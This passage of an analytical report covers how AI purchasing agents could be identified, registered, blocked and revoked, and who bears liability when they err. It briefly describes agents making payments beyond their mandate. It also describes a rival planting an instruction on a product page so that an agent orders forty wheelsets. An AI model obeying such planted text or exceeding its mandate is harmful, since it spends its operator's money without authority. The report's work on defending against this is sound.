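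Existing software registries use either open or curated admission. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for an agent registry, contrasts the open model of npm, which distributes JavaScript code, with the curated model of app stores and of CRAN, which distributes packages for the statistical language R. Open admission suits newcomers, while curation lets reviewers reject a bad package before anyone installs it. But removing a package from either kind of registry doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, so a registry of agent software can't serve as a kill switch for agents that people run themselves.

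A shop could require more identification as the risk rises. For example, it might let any agent browse but require registration for small purchases and a verified operator for large ones. This would keep much of the market open to hobbyists, though South raises the concern that the web could split into two tiers, with trusted agents admitted and anonymous ones restricted. The shop would also need to cap its total sales to unverified agents, because if identities are free, a cheat could evade a per-agent spending limit by creating more of them.

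### The NANDA index and AgentFacts

Project NANDA, whose contributors include researchers from MIT, Akamai and Cisco, aims to build a worldwide index of agents. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the design. The title refers to the Domain Name System, which converts website names into network addresses.

1. It looks up the agent's name in the index.
2. The index returns a short signed record with the agent's ID, the web addresses of its AgentFacts and the length of time the marketplace may keep the record.
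3. The marketplace downloads the AgentFacts, a longer document that describes the agent's abilities, network addresses and certifications. It can get this from the agent's own site or from a third party, which hides its interest from the operator.
4. It verifies the signature, makes sure the document has not expired and decides whether it trusts the issuer that signed it.
5. It checks the issuer's revocation list.
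6. It connects to the agent.

Splitting the information this way keeps the index small. An agent can change its network address every few minutes by updating its AgentFacts, without changing its index entry. An entry can also lead to a register run by a company or a government, which keeps control of its own agents.

Raskar and colleagues claim "sub-second revocation", but the design as described doesn't guarantee it. The design relies partly on credentials that last less than five minutes, and a shop that checks only the expiry date could accept one for nearly five minutes after it was withdrawn. A shop could also keep a copy of an index record for an hour, going by the example they give. After first contact, the two sides don't need the index again until their session expires. An agent removed from the index at 14:05 could therefore still be ordering at 15:00 from a shop that relied on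 a saved record.

The marketplace could avoid this by checking the issuer's revocation list before every order, but these online checks would add delays and make it dependent on the issuer. The paper leaves open who should set the storage times, and it leaves formal revocation protocols and dispute resolution to future work.

The paper's sample AgentFacts document, which is only an illustration, describes a translation agent from Salesforce. Salesforce both provides the agent and issues its certification, which lasts a year, and the document has no field that points to a revocation list. A shop that received the document would have only Salesforce's certification of its own agent, and no obvious place to check whether it was still valid.

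AgentFacts would still improve on the Agent Card, a simpler description file from Google's Agent2Agent protocol. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), which compares five registry designs, a service detects a change to an Agent Card only when it fetches the file again. The paper reports that AgentFacts allows revocation in under a second, the same figure that its designers give.

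### Identifiers without a central registrar

NANDA can also list agents that use decentralised identifiers (DIDs). An owner can create a DID without asking a central authority, and the DID leads to a document containing the owner's public keys. By itself, a DID lets a shop confirm only that two requests came from the same party. To learn anything else about the agent, the shop needs a verifiable credential, which is a statement about the agent signed by an issuer.

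The bicycle firm might create a DID for its purchasing agent and ask a trade association to confirm who runs it. The association checks the firm's papers and signs a credential that links the DID to the firm. When the agent connects to the marketplace, it presents the credential and signs a fresh message to prove that it holds the key for the DID. The marketplace verifies both signatures and looks up the credential's status. It doesn't need an account with the association or a contract with the firm.

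Any party can issue such a credential, including the bicycle firm itself or a fraudster who has invented a trade association. The signatures prove who issued the credential, but not whether the issuer checked anything. Every shop therefore needs its own list of trusted issuers or has to adopt someone else's, which brings back much of the central authority that DIDs were supposed to remove.

Revoking a credential is also hard without a central provider. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, so there is no reliable way to announce that it is no longer valid. The usual solution is to make credentials expire quickly, although this has drawbacks for long tasks. Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can force a disconnected system to learn of a revocation.

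DIDs don't resolve the conflict between privacy and shared blocking. If an agent uses a new DID at each shop, warning other shops about it is as hard as if it used single-use credentials. South sees promise in cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has permission without revealing who it is, but considers it a significant challenge to combine them with existing identity standards and regulations. A stable identifier seems worth some loss of privacy for an agent that spends a company's money, but the case is weaker for one that books somebody's medical appointments.

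### Certificates and the IETF drafts

Several people have submitted individual drafts on agent identity to the IETF, but none is an adopted standard. At least four drafts from 2026 use the name AIP, so a vendor claiming to support AIP would need to specify which one. Cao and Arango Gutierrez's version expired on 17 September, and Prakash's (2026) expired on 28 September. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) runs until January 2027.

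*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) may have been in development the longest of the four, and its June version is due to expire on 12 December. It combines DIDs with a registry and requires every action to be traceable to a person or an authorised organisation. The registry would publish a revocation list and send notices to subscribers. The draft addresses the problem of free identities with rules against mass registrations by one operator. It is meant to support security principles from NIST, the American standards agency, but states that following the draft does not by itself establish conformity with NIST's digital identity guidelines.

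A different approach extends the certificates that websites already use. Each request in the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) includes the agent's ID, its owner and the scope of its authority, but the basic version doesn't prove that these details are true. *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) describes an optional addition that puts all three into a certificate.

On an ordinary secure website, only the site presents a certificate. Under Hood's proposal, the agent also presents one when it connects, so the server can read the agent's identity and authority before looking at the request. The server can also receive a revocation notice during a session, rather than learning of the revocation only when the agent reconnects. The latest version of the proposal expires on 30 December 2026.

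Hood also proposes a public log of agent certificates. If it were complete, the log could supply the record that Firefox's method of compressing revocations needs. Agents have lacked such a record.

A certificate, like the signatures in Visa's protocol, has an effect only at services that ask for it. The same is true of every registry described here.

### One register, linked registers or a public ledger

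The organisations that share a registry also have to decide who holds the records. The main options are one central registry, several mutually recognised registries, and a public ledger (a shared record that many computers maintain together).

| | Central register | Linked registers | Public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a block | Fast, because there is one record to change | As slow as the slowest link or saved copy | Depends on how fast the ledger confirms changes and services read them |
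| Single point of failure | The register itself | Each register for its own agents, and any index they share | No single server, but a fault in the registry's program affects everyone |
| Privacy | The operator can see who looks up which agent | Each register sees only part of the traffic | Anyone can read the history, though a service can search its own copy in private |
| Who can be compelled to act | The operator | Each register, for its own agents | The agent's owner and the services that read the ledger, but perhaps nobody who can remove the entry |

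A central register would make the best kill switch because it has one record for each agent and one operator whom a court or regulator can order to change that record. Almost all the main software registries are centralised, and *AgentHub* predicts that centralisation will be useful for agents too. But the operator of a register that can stop a rogue agent everywhere could also use it to stop a lawful one, by mistake or under pressure from a government.

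ERC-8004, a scheme for Ethereum and similar blockchains, shows how a ledger might work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes its three registries, which record agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks on agents' work. Each new agent gets the next number in sequence and a file in which it declares its own abilities. The study found no working version of the registry of independent checks on the main networks it examined, so shops there can check an agent's identity and feedback but can't use the scheme's own form of outside verification.

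An agent's identity in ERC-8004 is a token that its owner can transfer. This is convenient if a firm sells its business along with its agent, but a fraudster could also buy an identity with years of good feedback instead of starting again with an empty record. A shop dealing with the agent would have to notice the change of owner and decide how much of the old reputation still counts.

Linked registers are the most likely outcome for payments, since Visa, Mastercard and Ant International have said that each network will keep its own checks and decisions. They also suit companies that don't want a rival to control their agents' status. But for a block to carry over from one register to another, the registers would need to record which of their IDs belong to the same agent or operator, and to notify one another when they withdraw an ID. Without a record of which IDs correspond, a warning from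 one register may not match any entry in another.

### No Let's Encrypt for agents

All of these designs need somebody to confirm that an agent belongs to the operator it claims. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues found that the technical standards for this were mature but no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials existed. Companies that run agent platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to anyone else's. People who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer.

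Reid and colleagues compare this with websites before Let's Encrypt, which made encrypted connections nearly universal by issuing certificates free and automatically. They see no single organisation with the standing or the funding to do the same for agents. They suggest a standards body with government funding, but none had taken on the job. The Know Your Agent framework that the three payment companies announced a month later could fill part of the gap, but only for payments.

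The task is harder than the comparison with Let's Encrypt suggests. Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that an applicant controls a web address, which software can test in seconds. As Raskar and colleagues observe, a website's certificate reveals nothing about an agent's code or behaviour. It doesn't necessarily identify who runs the site either. An issuer that verified operators would have to examine documents and deal with forgeries, and somebody would have to pay for that. Let's Encrypt could also rely on a handful of browser makers to decide which issuers to accept, whereas thousands of shops and banks would have to decide for agents.

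Tying agents to web addresses would be a cheaper start. South describes a proposal in which a program publishes its description at an address its operator controls, and services fetch it from there. The bicycle firm could do this for nothing on its existing website, while a hobbyist would need only a domain name, often about $10 a year. Shops would then have a name to block and an owner to contact. This might be enough for an order of inner tubes, but a fraudster could buy another domain just as cheaply, so a bank would still want a verified operator before it let an agent move $50,000.

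## Who may add an agent to a shared list, and who answers for mistakes

Even if the marketplace can name the purchasing agent in a register that every bank and shop consults, somebody has to decide whether a complaint about forty wheelsets justifies an entry. The register's members have to agree who may report an agent, what evidence a report needs, whether other firms must act on an entry, how long an entry lasts and how the operator can get it removed.

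Financial firms have already had to answer these questions about people and businesses. Card processors share a list of shops they have dropped, British lenders share a database of suspected fraud, and American banks can warn one another directly.

### Who may report, and on what evidence

Acquirers, the banks that process card payments for shops, add shops to MATCH, Mastercard's list of dropped shops. When an acquirer ends its contract with a shop, Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires the acquirer to list the shop within five days if it has reason to believe that one of a fixed set of conditions applies. Some conditions are numerical, such as "excessive chargebacks", which requires that payments reversed after a dispute exceed 1.5% of the shop's Mastercard sales and total at least $5,000. Others, such as "violation of standards", leave more to the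 acquirer's judgement.

Acquirers and some approved payment companies can add a shop to the list, but the shop's competitors cannot. The acquirer has seen the shop's payments and gives up its fees when it drops the shop. A marketplace that reported somebody else's purchasing agent might lose nothing by doing so.

Cifas, a British non-profit, runs the National Fraud Database for its members. Its *National Fraud Database Principles* require members to contribute their own cases if they want to see other members' cases. Each case must meet a four-part standard of proof, which starts with reasonable grounds to believe that there has been fraud, well below the criminal standard. In *DRN 3619227*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision on a complaint about Halifax, the ombudsman explained that an entry requires neither proof of fraud nor a conviction.

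Cifas also has a separate Intelligence Service, but members must file a case in a main database if they have enough evidence to do so. A register of agents could use the same division so that a shop would not mistake an unproven tip for a finding.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial institutions share suspicions directly with one another, without a central list, and protects them from civil liability for doing so. In June 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury unit responsible for the scheme, clarified that they may share information about fraud, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*. A bank can warn another bank without knowing whether the suspect is a customer there. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* explains that the second bank can use the warning to decide whether to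 open or keep an account.

Sphinx's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, a compliance vendor's guide, lists four conditions for the legal protection: the bank must notify FinCEN that it is taking part, verify the other institution, share for a permitted purpose and keep the information confidential. Sphinx says roughly 6,100 of the more than 324,000 institutions that file reports under the same body of law take part, or about 2%.

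JPMorgan could probably use section 314(b) to warn Wells Fargo about an agent it suspected of fraud. The section apparently would not protect a warning to a parts marketplace, because the marketplace is not a financial institution. It also might not protect a warning about an agent that had misread its instructions and ordered too many wheels, since nobody would suspect a crime.

### How long an entry lasts, and how to remove it

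MATCH deletes entries after five years, and Cifas can keep them for up to six. Those periods make some sense for a dishonest business owner, but an agent may have a new model and new instructions within a month. The right period depends on what the entry names. A stolen key can stay on the list forever, because nobody honest should use it again. An entry for a faulty software version should end when the operator has replaced that version, while a ban on a fraudulent operator might reasonably last for years.

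A shop has few ways to leave MATCH early. Mastercard may remove an entry if the acquirer reports that it was a mistake, or if the shop was listed for failing card-security standards and has since met them. A shop listed for excessive chargebacks in 2026 because its courier lost parcels could therefore stay on the list until 2031, even if it changed couriers the next day. In December 2025, The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, described the reasons for removal as "extremely limited".

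The shop also has to go through the acquirer that listed it. The acquirer must answer a removal request within 30 days and is responsible for the entry's accuracy. Mastercard can penalise the acquirer for failing to list a shop, but can penalise it for a data error only if it doesn't correct the error in reasonable time. A cautious acquirer therefore has good reason to list a doubtful shop, and a register of agents with similar penalties would probably end up listing many doubtful agents.

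Cifas' *National Fraud Database Legitimate Interests Assessment* describes three steps for challenging an entry. People ask Cifas what it holds about them, raise the matter with the member that filed the case, and then ask Cifas to review the complaint. This route is clearer than MATCH's, but a person has to know that the entry exists.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5142306* covers a complaint by Mr R, whom the lender Principality had reported for supplying altered bank statements. He found out about the report only when another provider told him it was closing his current account. He said he had filtered the transaction list in his banking app to show his income and printed the result. Cifas reviewed the report and considered it justified, so he went to the ombudsman.

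His case shows how a misunderstanding at one firm can make somebody lose an account at another. An operator could similarly discover that its agent had been listed when shops that had never had trouble with the agent began to refuse it. A register should notify the operator when it lists an agent and give the reporter's name and the evidence, unless this would help a thief.

The ombudsman does not shorten an entry just because time has passed. A provisional decision in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5951161* found that the lender had met the standard of proof, and that it would be unfair to make the lender remove the marker before six years were up. The ombudsman acknowledged that the effects could be serious and weighed them against the need to protect other firms.

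Problems with information shared under section 314(b) are harder to trace, because the banks keep it confidential and there is no central entry to inspect. A Reuters review of complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, published by Carrier Management (2017), found several from people who suffered hardship after Wells Fargo unexpectedly froze or closed their accounts. Some described fraudulent deposits of unknown origin. The report does not link these closures to section 314(b), so they show the harm a mistaken closure can do, but not how often shared warnings cause one.

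### One million agents and a good detector

Suppose there are one million agents, of which 1,000 are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It lists 990 harmful agents and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the agents on the list should not be there. Even an accurate detector produces this result because harmless agents outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1.

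The register could require reports from two firms, each with its own detector. If their errors are independent, the expected numbers are

*harmful: 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 980*

*harmless: 999,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 100*

Requiring a second report removes almost all the false entries from the list and only ten of the harmful agents. This assumes the reports are independent, meaning that a false flag at one firm makes a false flag at the other no more likely. That assumption will often be wrong, since both firms may have bought the same detector, or the second may flag an agent because it has heard about the first report.

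The table shows what happens if the second firm simply copies the first firm's verdict in some cases and judges independently in the others.

| Rule | Harmful agents listed | Harmless agents listed | Share of the list that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two reports, none copied | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two reports, 10% copied | 981 | 1,089 | 47% |
| Two reports, 50% copied | 985 | 5,045 | 16% |

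If the second firm copies only one verdict in ten, harmless agents again outnumber harmful ones. The register's operators should therefore ask what each report is based on, and count two reports from the same vendor's software as one.

The calculation assumes that exactly two firms check each agent, but a purchasing agent might visit 100 shops. If each shop independently has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless agent, the chance that at least two do so is about 26%. Across 999,000 harmless agents, that is roughly 264,000 false entries. The register would have to take into account how many firms had checked an agent and found nothing wrong.

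The faulty purchasing agent in the earlier examples costs $300 a minute, so waiting 20 minutes for a second report would cost $6,000. If an agent cheats each shop only once, a second report may never come because the other shops may not notice.

Firms could get fewer false alarms from the same detector by using it only on agents that have already drawn a complaint from a customer or shop. Suppose there are 10,000 such agents, including all 1,000 harmful ones. The detector would flag 990 harmful agents and 90 harmless ones. In practice, some harmful agents would have drawn no complaint, so this approach would miss more than the 10 harmful agents missed in this example.

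### Reports from a rival

Some false reports are deliberate. Suppose another repair firm wants the last carbon frames in a sale and reports the bicycle firm's agent for fraud. If the report stops the agent for an hour, the rival gets the frames and may not care that the register clears the agent that afternoon. Requiring two reports doesn't help much if the rival can send the second from a company it has just set up.

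Mastercard, which faces similar problems, forbids acquirers to use MATCH, or threaten to use it, to collect debts over minor matters. It investigates shops accused of forcing people to make payments only after at least two card issuers send separate claims about unrelated cardholders, with a police report for at least one of them. In a Brazilian programme for shops registered under the wrong type of business, Mastercard charges an issuer 25,000 reais if it finds the issuer's claim unsubstantiated. A fee of that size would deter small shops from reporting agents, so a register might charge only firms whose reports repeatedly prove unsubstantiated.

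A rival could also provoke the misconduct. It might plant an instruction on a product page that makes the purchasing agent order forty wheelsets, then report the agent with a genuine record of the order. The agent would need to stop, but the operator would be a victim. MATCH has a reason code for identity theft, and Mastercard warns acquirers that the victim may not know somebody used their name. An agent register needs a similar code for attacks, so that other firms don't treat the operator as dishonest.

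A short suspension followed by a review is a reasonable compromise between speed and fairness. One report with evidence could freeze an agent's new payments for an hour, and the freeze would end automatically unless a reviewer extended it. Revocation would require a review by someone other than the reporter and a chance for the operator to reply. Mastercard does something similar with shops that have already met the criteria of its programme on forced payments. If another claim arrives within 12 months, it lists the shop as "under investigation", then either deletes the entry or changes it to one for illegal transactions.

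If one report were enough to suspend an agent, the detector in the example would produce 10,980 suspensions, and reviewing them at half an hour each would take 5,490 hours of staff time. The register would also have to limit repeat suspensions, because a rival could otherwise send a new report every hour. For an agent that orders hospital supplies, a lower spending limit would be safer than a complete freeze.

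### Whether other firms must obey

A binding block has an advantage because a harmful agent refused by 99 shops can still spend the money at the hundredth. Each shop also has a reason to ignore the list, because it gains a sale while the loss may fall on somebody else. Shops skipped the printed lists of stolen cards for much the same reason. If every member has to obey, no shop loses business to a less careful competitor.

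But a binding block also spreads every mistake to every member. If each entry needed only one report, 9,990 harmless agents would lose access everywhere at once. A firm that can decide for itself might still accept a listed agent because the agent has paid its bills for two years, or because the firm sells inner tubes so cheap that a bad order hardly matters. Mastercard leaves room for this kind of judgement by requiring acquirers to search MATCH before they take on a shop, but letting them accept one that is listed.

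Firms do not always use their freedom to investigate each entry on a list, because refusing everybody on it is quicker. Wikipedia quotes Cifas as saying that members can decline people automatically if they "are deemed an immediate fraud risk". An advisory list can become close to binding if its members set their software to refuse every match.

A member's obligation to refuse a listed agent should probably depend on who made the entry. If the bicycle firm announces that it has dismissed its own agent, nobody else needs to judge whether it was right to, and every member should have to refuse the agent. The same is true when an issuer revokes a credential it granted. A third party's accusation may be wrong or dishonest, so it could instead trigger a brief suspension. After that, each firm would decide for itself whether to refuse the agent, unless a review had confirmed the accusation.

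### Blocks that protect a company's own business

Banks and shops may have commercial reasons to exclude an agent that has done nothing wrong. Banks, for example, can lend out cash that customers don't bother to move, as Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of Wealth.com, points out in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*.

Some companies that restrict outside agents also offer their own. The Blaze reports that Amazon directs users to its Alexa shopping assistant, and National Law Review notes that Schwab has launched an assistant, Charley. According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citi's new terms make customers responsible for what outside agents do, but customers who use the bank's own AI tools take on no extra liability.

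The security concerns may still be genuine. A bank can vet and limit its own assistant in ways that it cannot vet or limit a third party's. Rapid withdrawals could also harm more than a bank's profits. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* warns that agents might make a bank run worse. But an outsider would find it hard to tell a prudent block from a self-interested one, and a shared list would make the self-interested ones more powerful. If several banks jointly shut out an assistant that was moving deposits elsewhere, competition authorities would have more reason to object than if one bank had acted alone.

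A register could reduce this risk by accepting only reports of misconduct, such as fraud or payments beyond an agent's mandate. A company's policy of refusing outside agents would not be a valid reason to list one. Banks and shops should not control appeals, because whoever decides them would sometimes have to rule against the register's largest members.

American regulators have not settled how far banks may go to keep agents out. A 2024 rule under section 1033, which covers customers' rights to their financial data, would have required banks to share account data with third parties the customer had authorised. A court blocked its enforcement, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is reconsidering it. According to National Law Review, the open questions include who counts as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for access.

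### Limits on sharing data about people

An entry that names only a company's agent usually raises few privacy problems. An entry for one person's assistant raises more, because the assistant's identifier can lead to that person. Cifas' *Information for consumers* lists device identifiers, such as IP addresses, among the personal information that members share. An agent's permanent ID would probably belong in the same category.

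Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), firms that share such data need a legal basis, and people have rights to see the data and correct it. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A trust score for consumers' agents could fall under the same rule if banks refused every agent below a set score. Mastercard seems to expect legal differences between countries, since its investigators ask about an acquirer's MATCH search only "where permitted by applicable law".

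Cifas runs a large fraud database under Britain's version of the GDPR. It relies on its members' legitimate interest in preventing fraud, and a member must tell people in advance how it may use their data. A shop that let an unknown agent check out as a guest might never have given the agent's user this notice, which could prevent the shop from filing a report that named the user.

In the United States, the main limits come from section 314(b), which protects banks from lawsuits over the information they share only if they meet its conditions. McDermott reports that this protection can extend to foreign institutions in certain situations, which matters for a register that payment networks run across borders. Because of the protection, somebody who loses an account over a false warning may be unable to sue the bank that sent it.

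### What the new bank terms make customers pay for

Wells Fargo customers now use agents at their own risk, and the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came from the customer, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. Realtid reports that customers are responsible even if the agent does more than they authorised, that the bank accepts no duty to check the agent's authority, and that customers remain liable until they tell the bank they have withdrawn that authority.

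JPMorgan's terms also make customers who give an agent access despite the bank's ban responsible for all the risks and losses, including those from actions they did not intend. Realtid dates this change to 27 October, but National Law Review describes an updated agreement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under that agreement, giving an agent access authorises everything the agent does.

These terms cannot remove rights that the law guarantees. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. A customer who promptly reports an unauthorised payment typically loses at most $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. The bank refunds the rest, though it may recover a card payment from the shop.

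The outcome then depends on whether the payment was unauthorised. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised payment excludes payments by a person to whom the customer gave the means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. This helps explain why Wells Fargo wants notice. It is unclear how the rule applies to an agent, because software is not a person in law. A bank could argue that a customer who gave Muse a password had given it to Meta. If thieves then stole the password from Meta, the customer would have a better case, because nobody had given it to the thieves. Realtid reports that Citi's terms nevertheless hold customers responsible if an AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked.

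Regulators have not resolved who answers for an AI agent's mistakes. National Law Review reports that they have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. Bank of America is developing its own protocols to decide who would be liable for payments that an AI agent authorises, according to IBTimes UK.

The bicycle firm has less protection, because Regulation E covers only consumers. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* made customers responsible for any wire transfer that passed the bank's security checks, "even if the Order was not authorized by you". An agent with the owner's password might well pass those checks.

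### A revocation that arrived too late

Suppose a consumer withdraws an assistant's authority at 14:05, and the assistant moves $2,000 out of the account at 14:20. If the consumer told the bank at 14:05, the bank should bear most or all of the loss under Regulation E, even if one of its systems missed the update. The consumer has done what the rule requires and cannot check the bank's systems. If the consumer told only the company behind the assistant, the bank could reasonably say that nobody had told it. The consumer would then have to claim against that company, whose terms may limit what it pays.

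Customers can more easily notify the bank about a connection that the bank itself approved. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* (2024), a customer can end such a connection by giving the bank the name of the company and the accounts concerned. The bank can then stop sharing data, whether or not the company cooperates.

If the payment was made by card, the bank may refund the customer and try to recover the money from the shop, which would have to prove that the customer had authorised the purchase. A mandate signed the day before would show that the customer had given permission, but not that it was still in force at 14:20. The shop might fairly answer that the bank knew the permission had been withdrawn and approved the payment anyway.

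Consumer law does not settle who pays when a business buys on credit. When the marketplace acknowledges a "session revoked" message from the bicycle firm's identity provider, it does not promise to stop taking orders. If it keeps taking them, its contract with the firm determines who pays.

A shared scheme could fill this gap by making each member liable for payments it accepts after receiving a valid revocation. The issuer would have to prove that the revocation had arrived, but a signed, timestamped receipt would be much cheaper than the manual audits that card issuers once needed. Small shops might refuse to join if they became liable immediately, so the scheme would probably have to allow them a few minutes to act. At $300 a minute, the rules would still have to assign liability for the $1,500 in payments accepted during a five-minute allowance.
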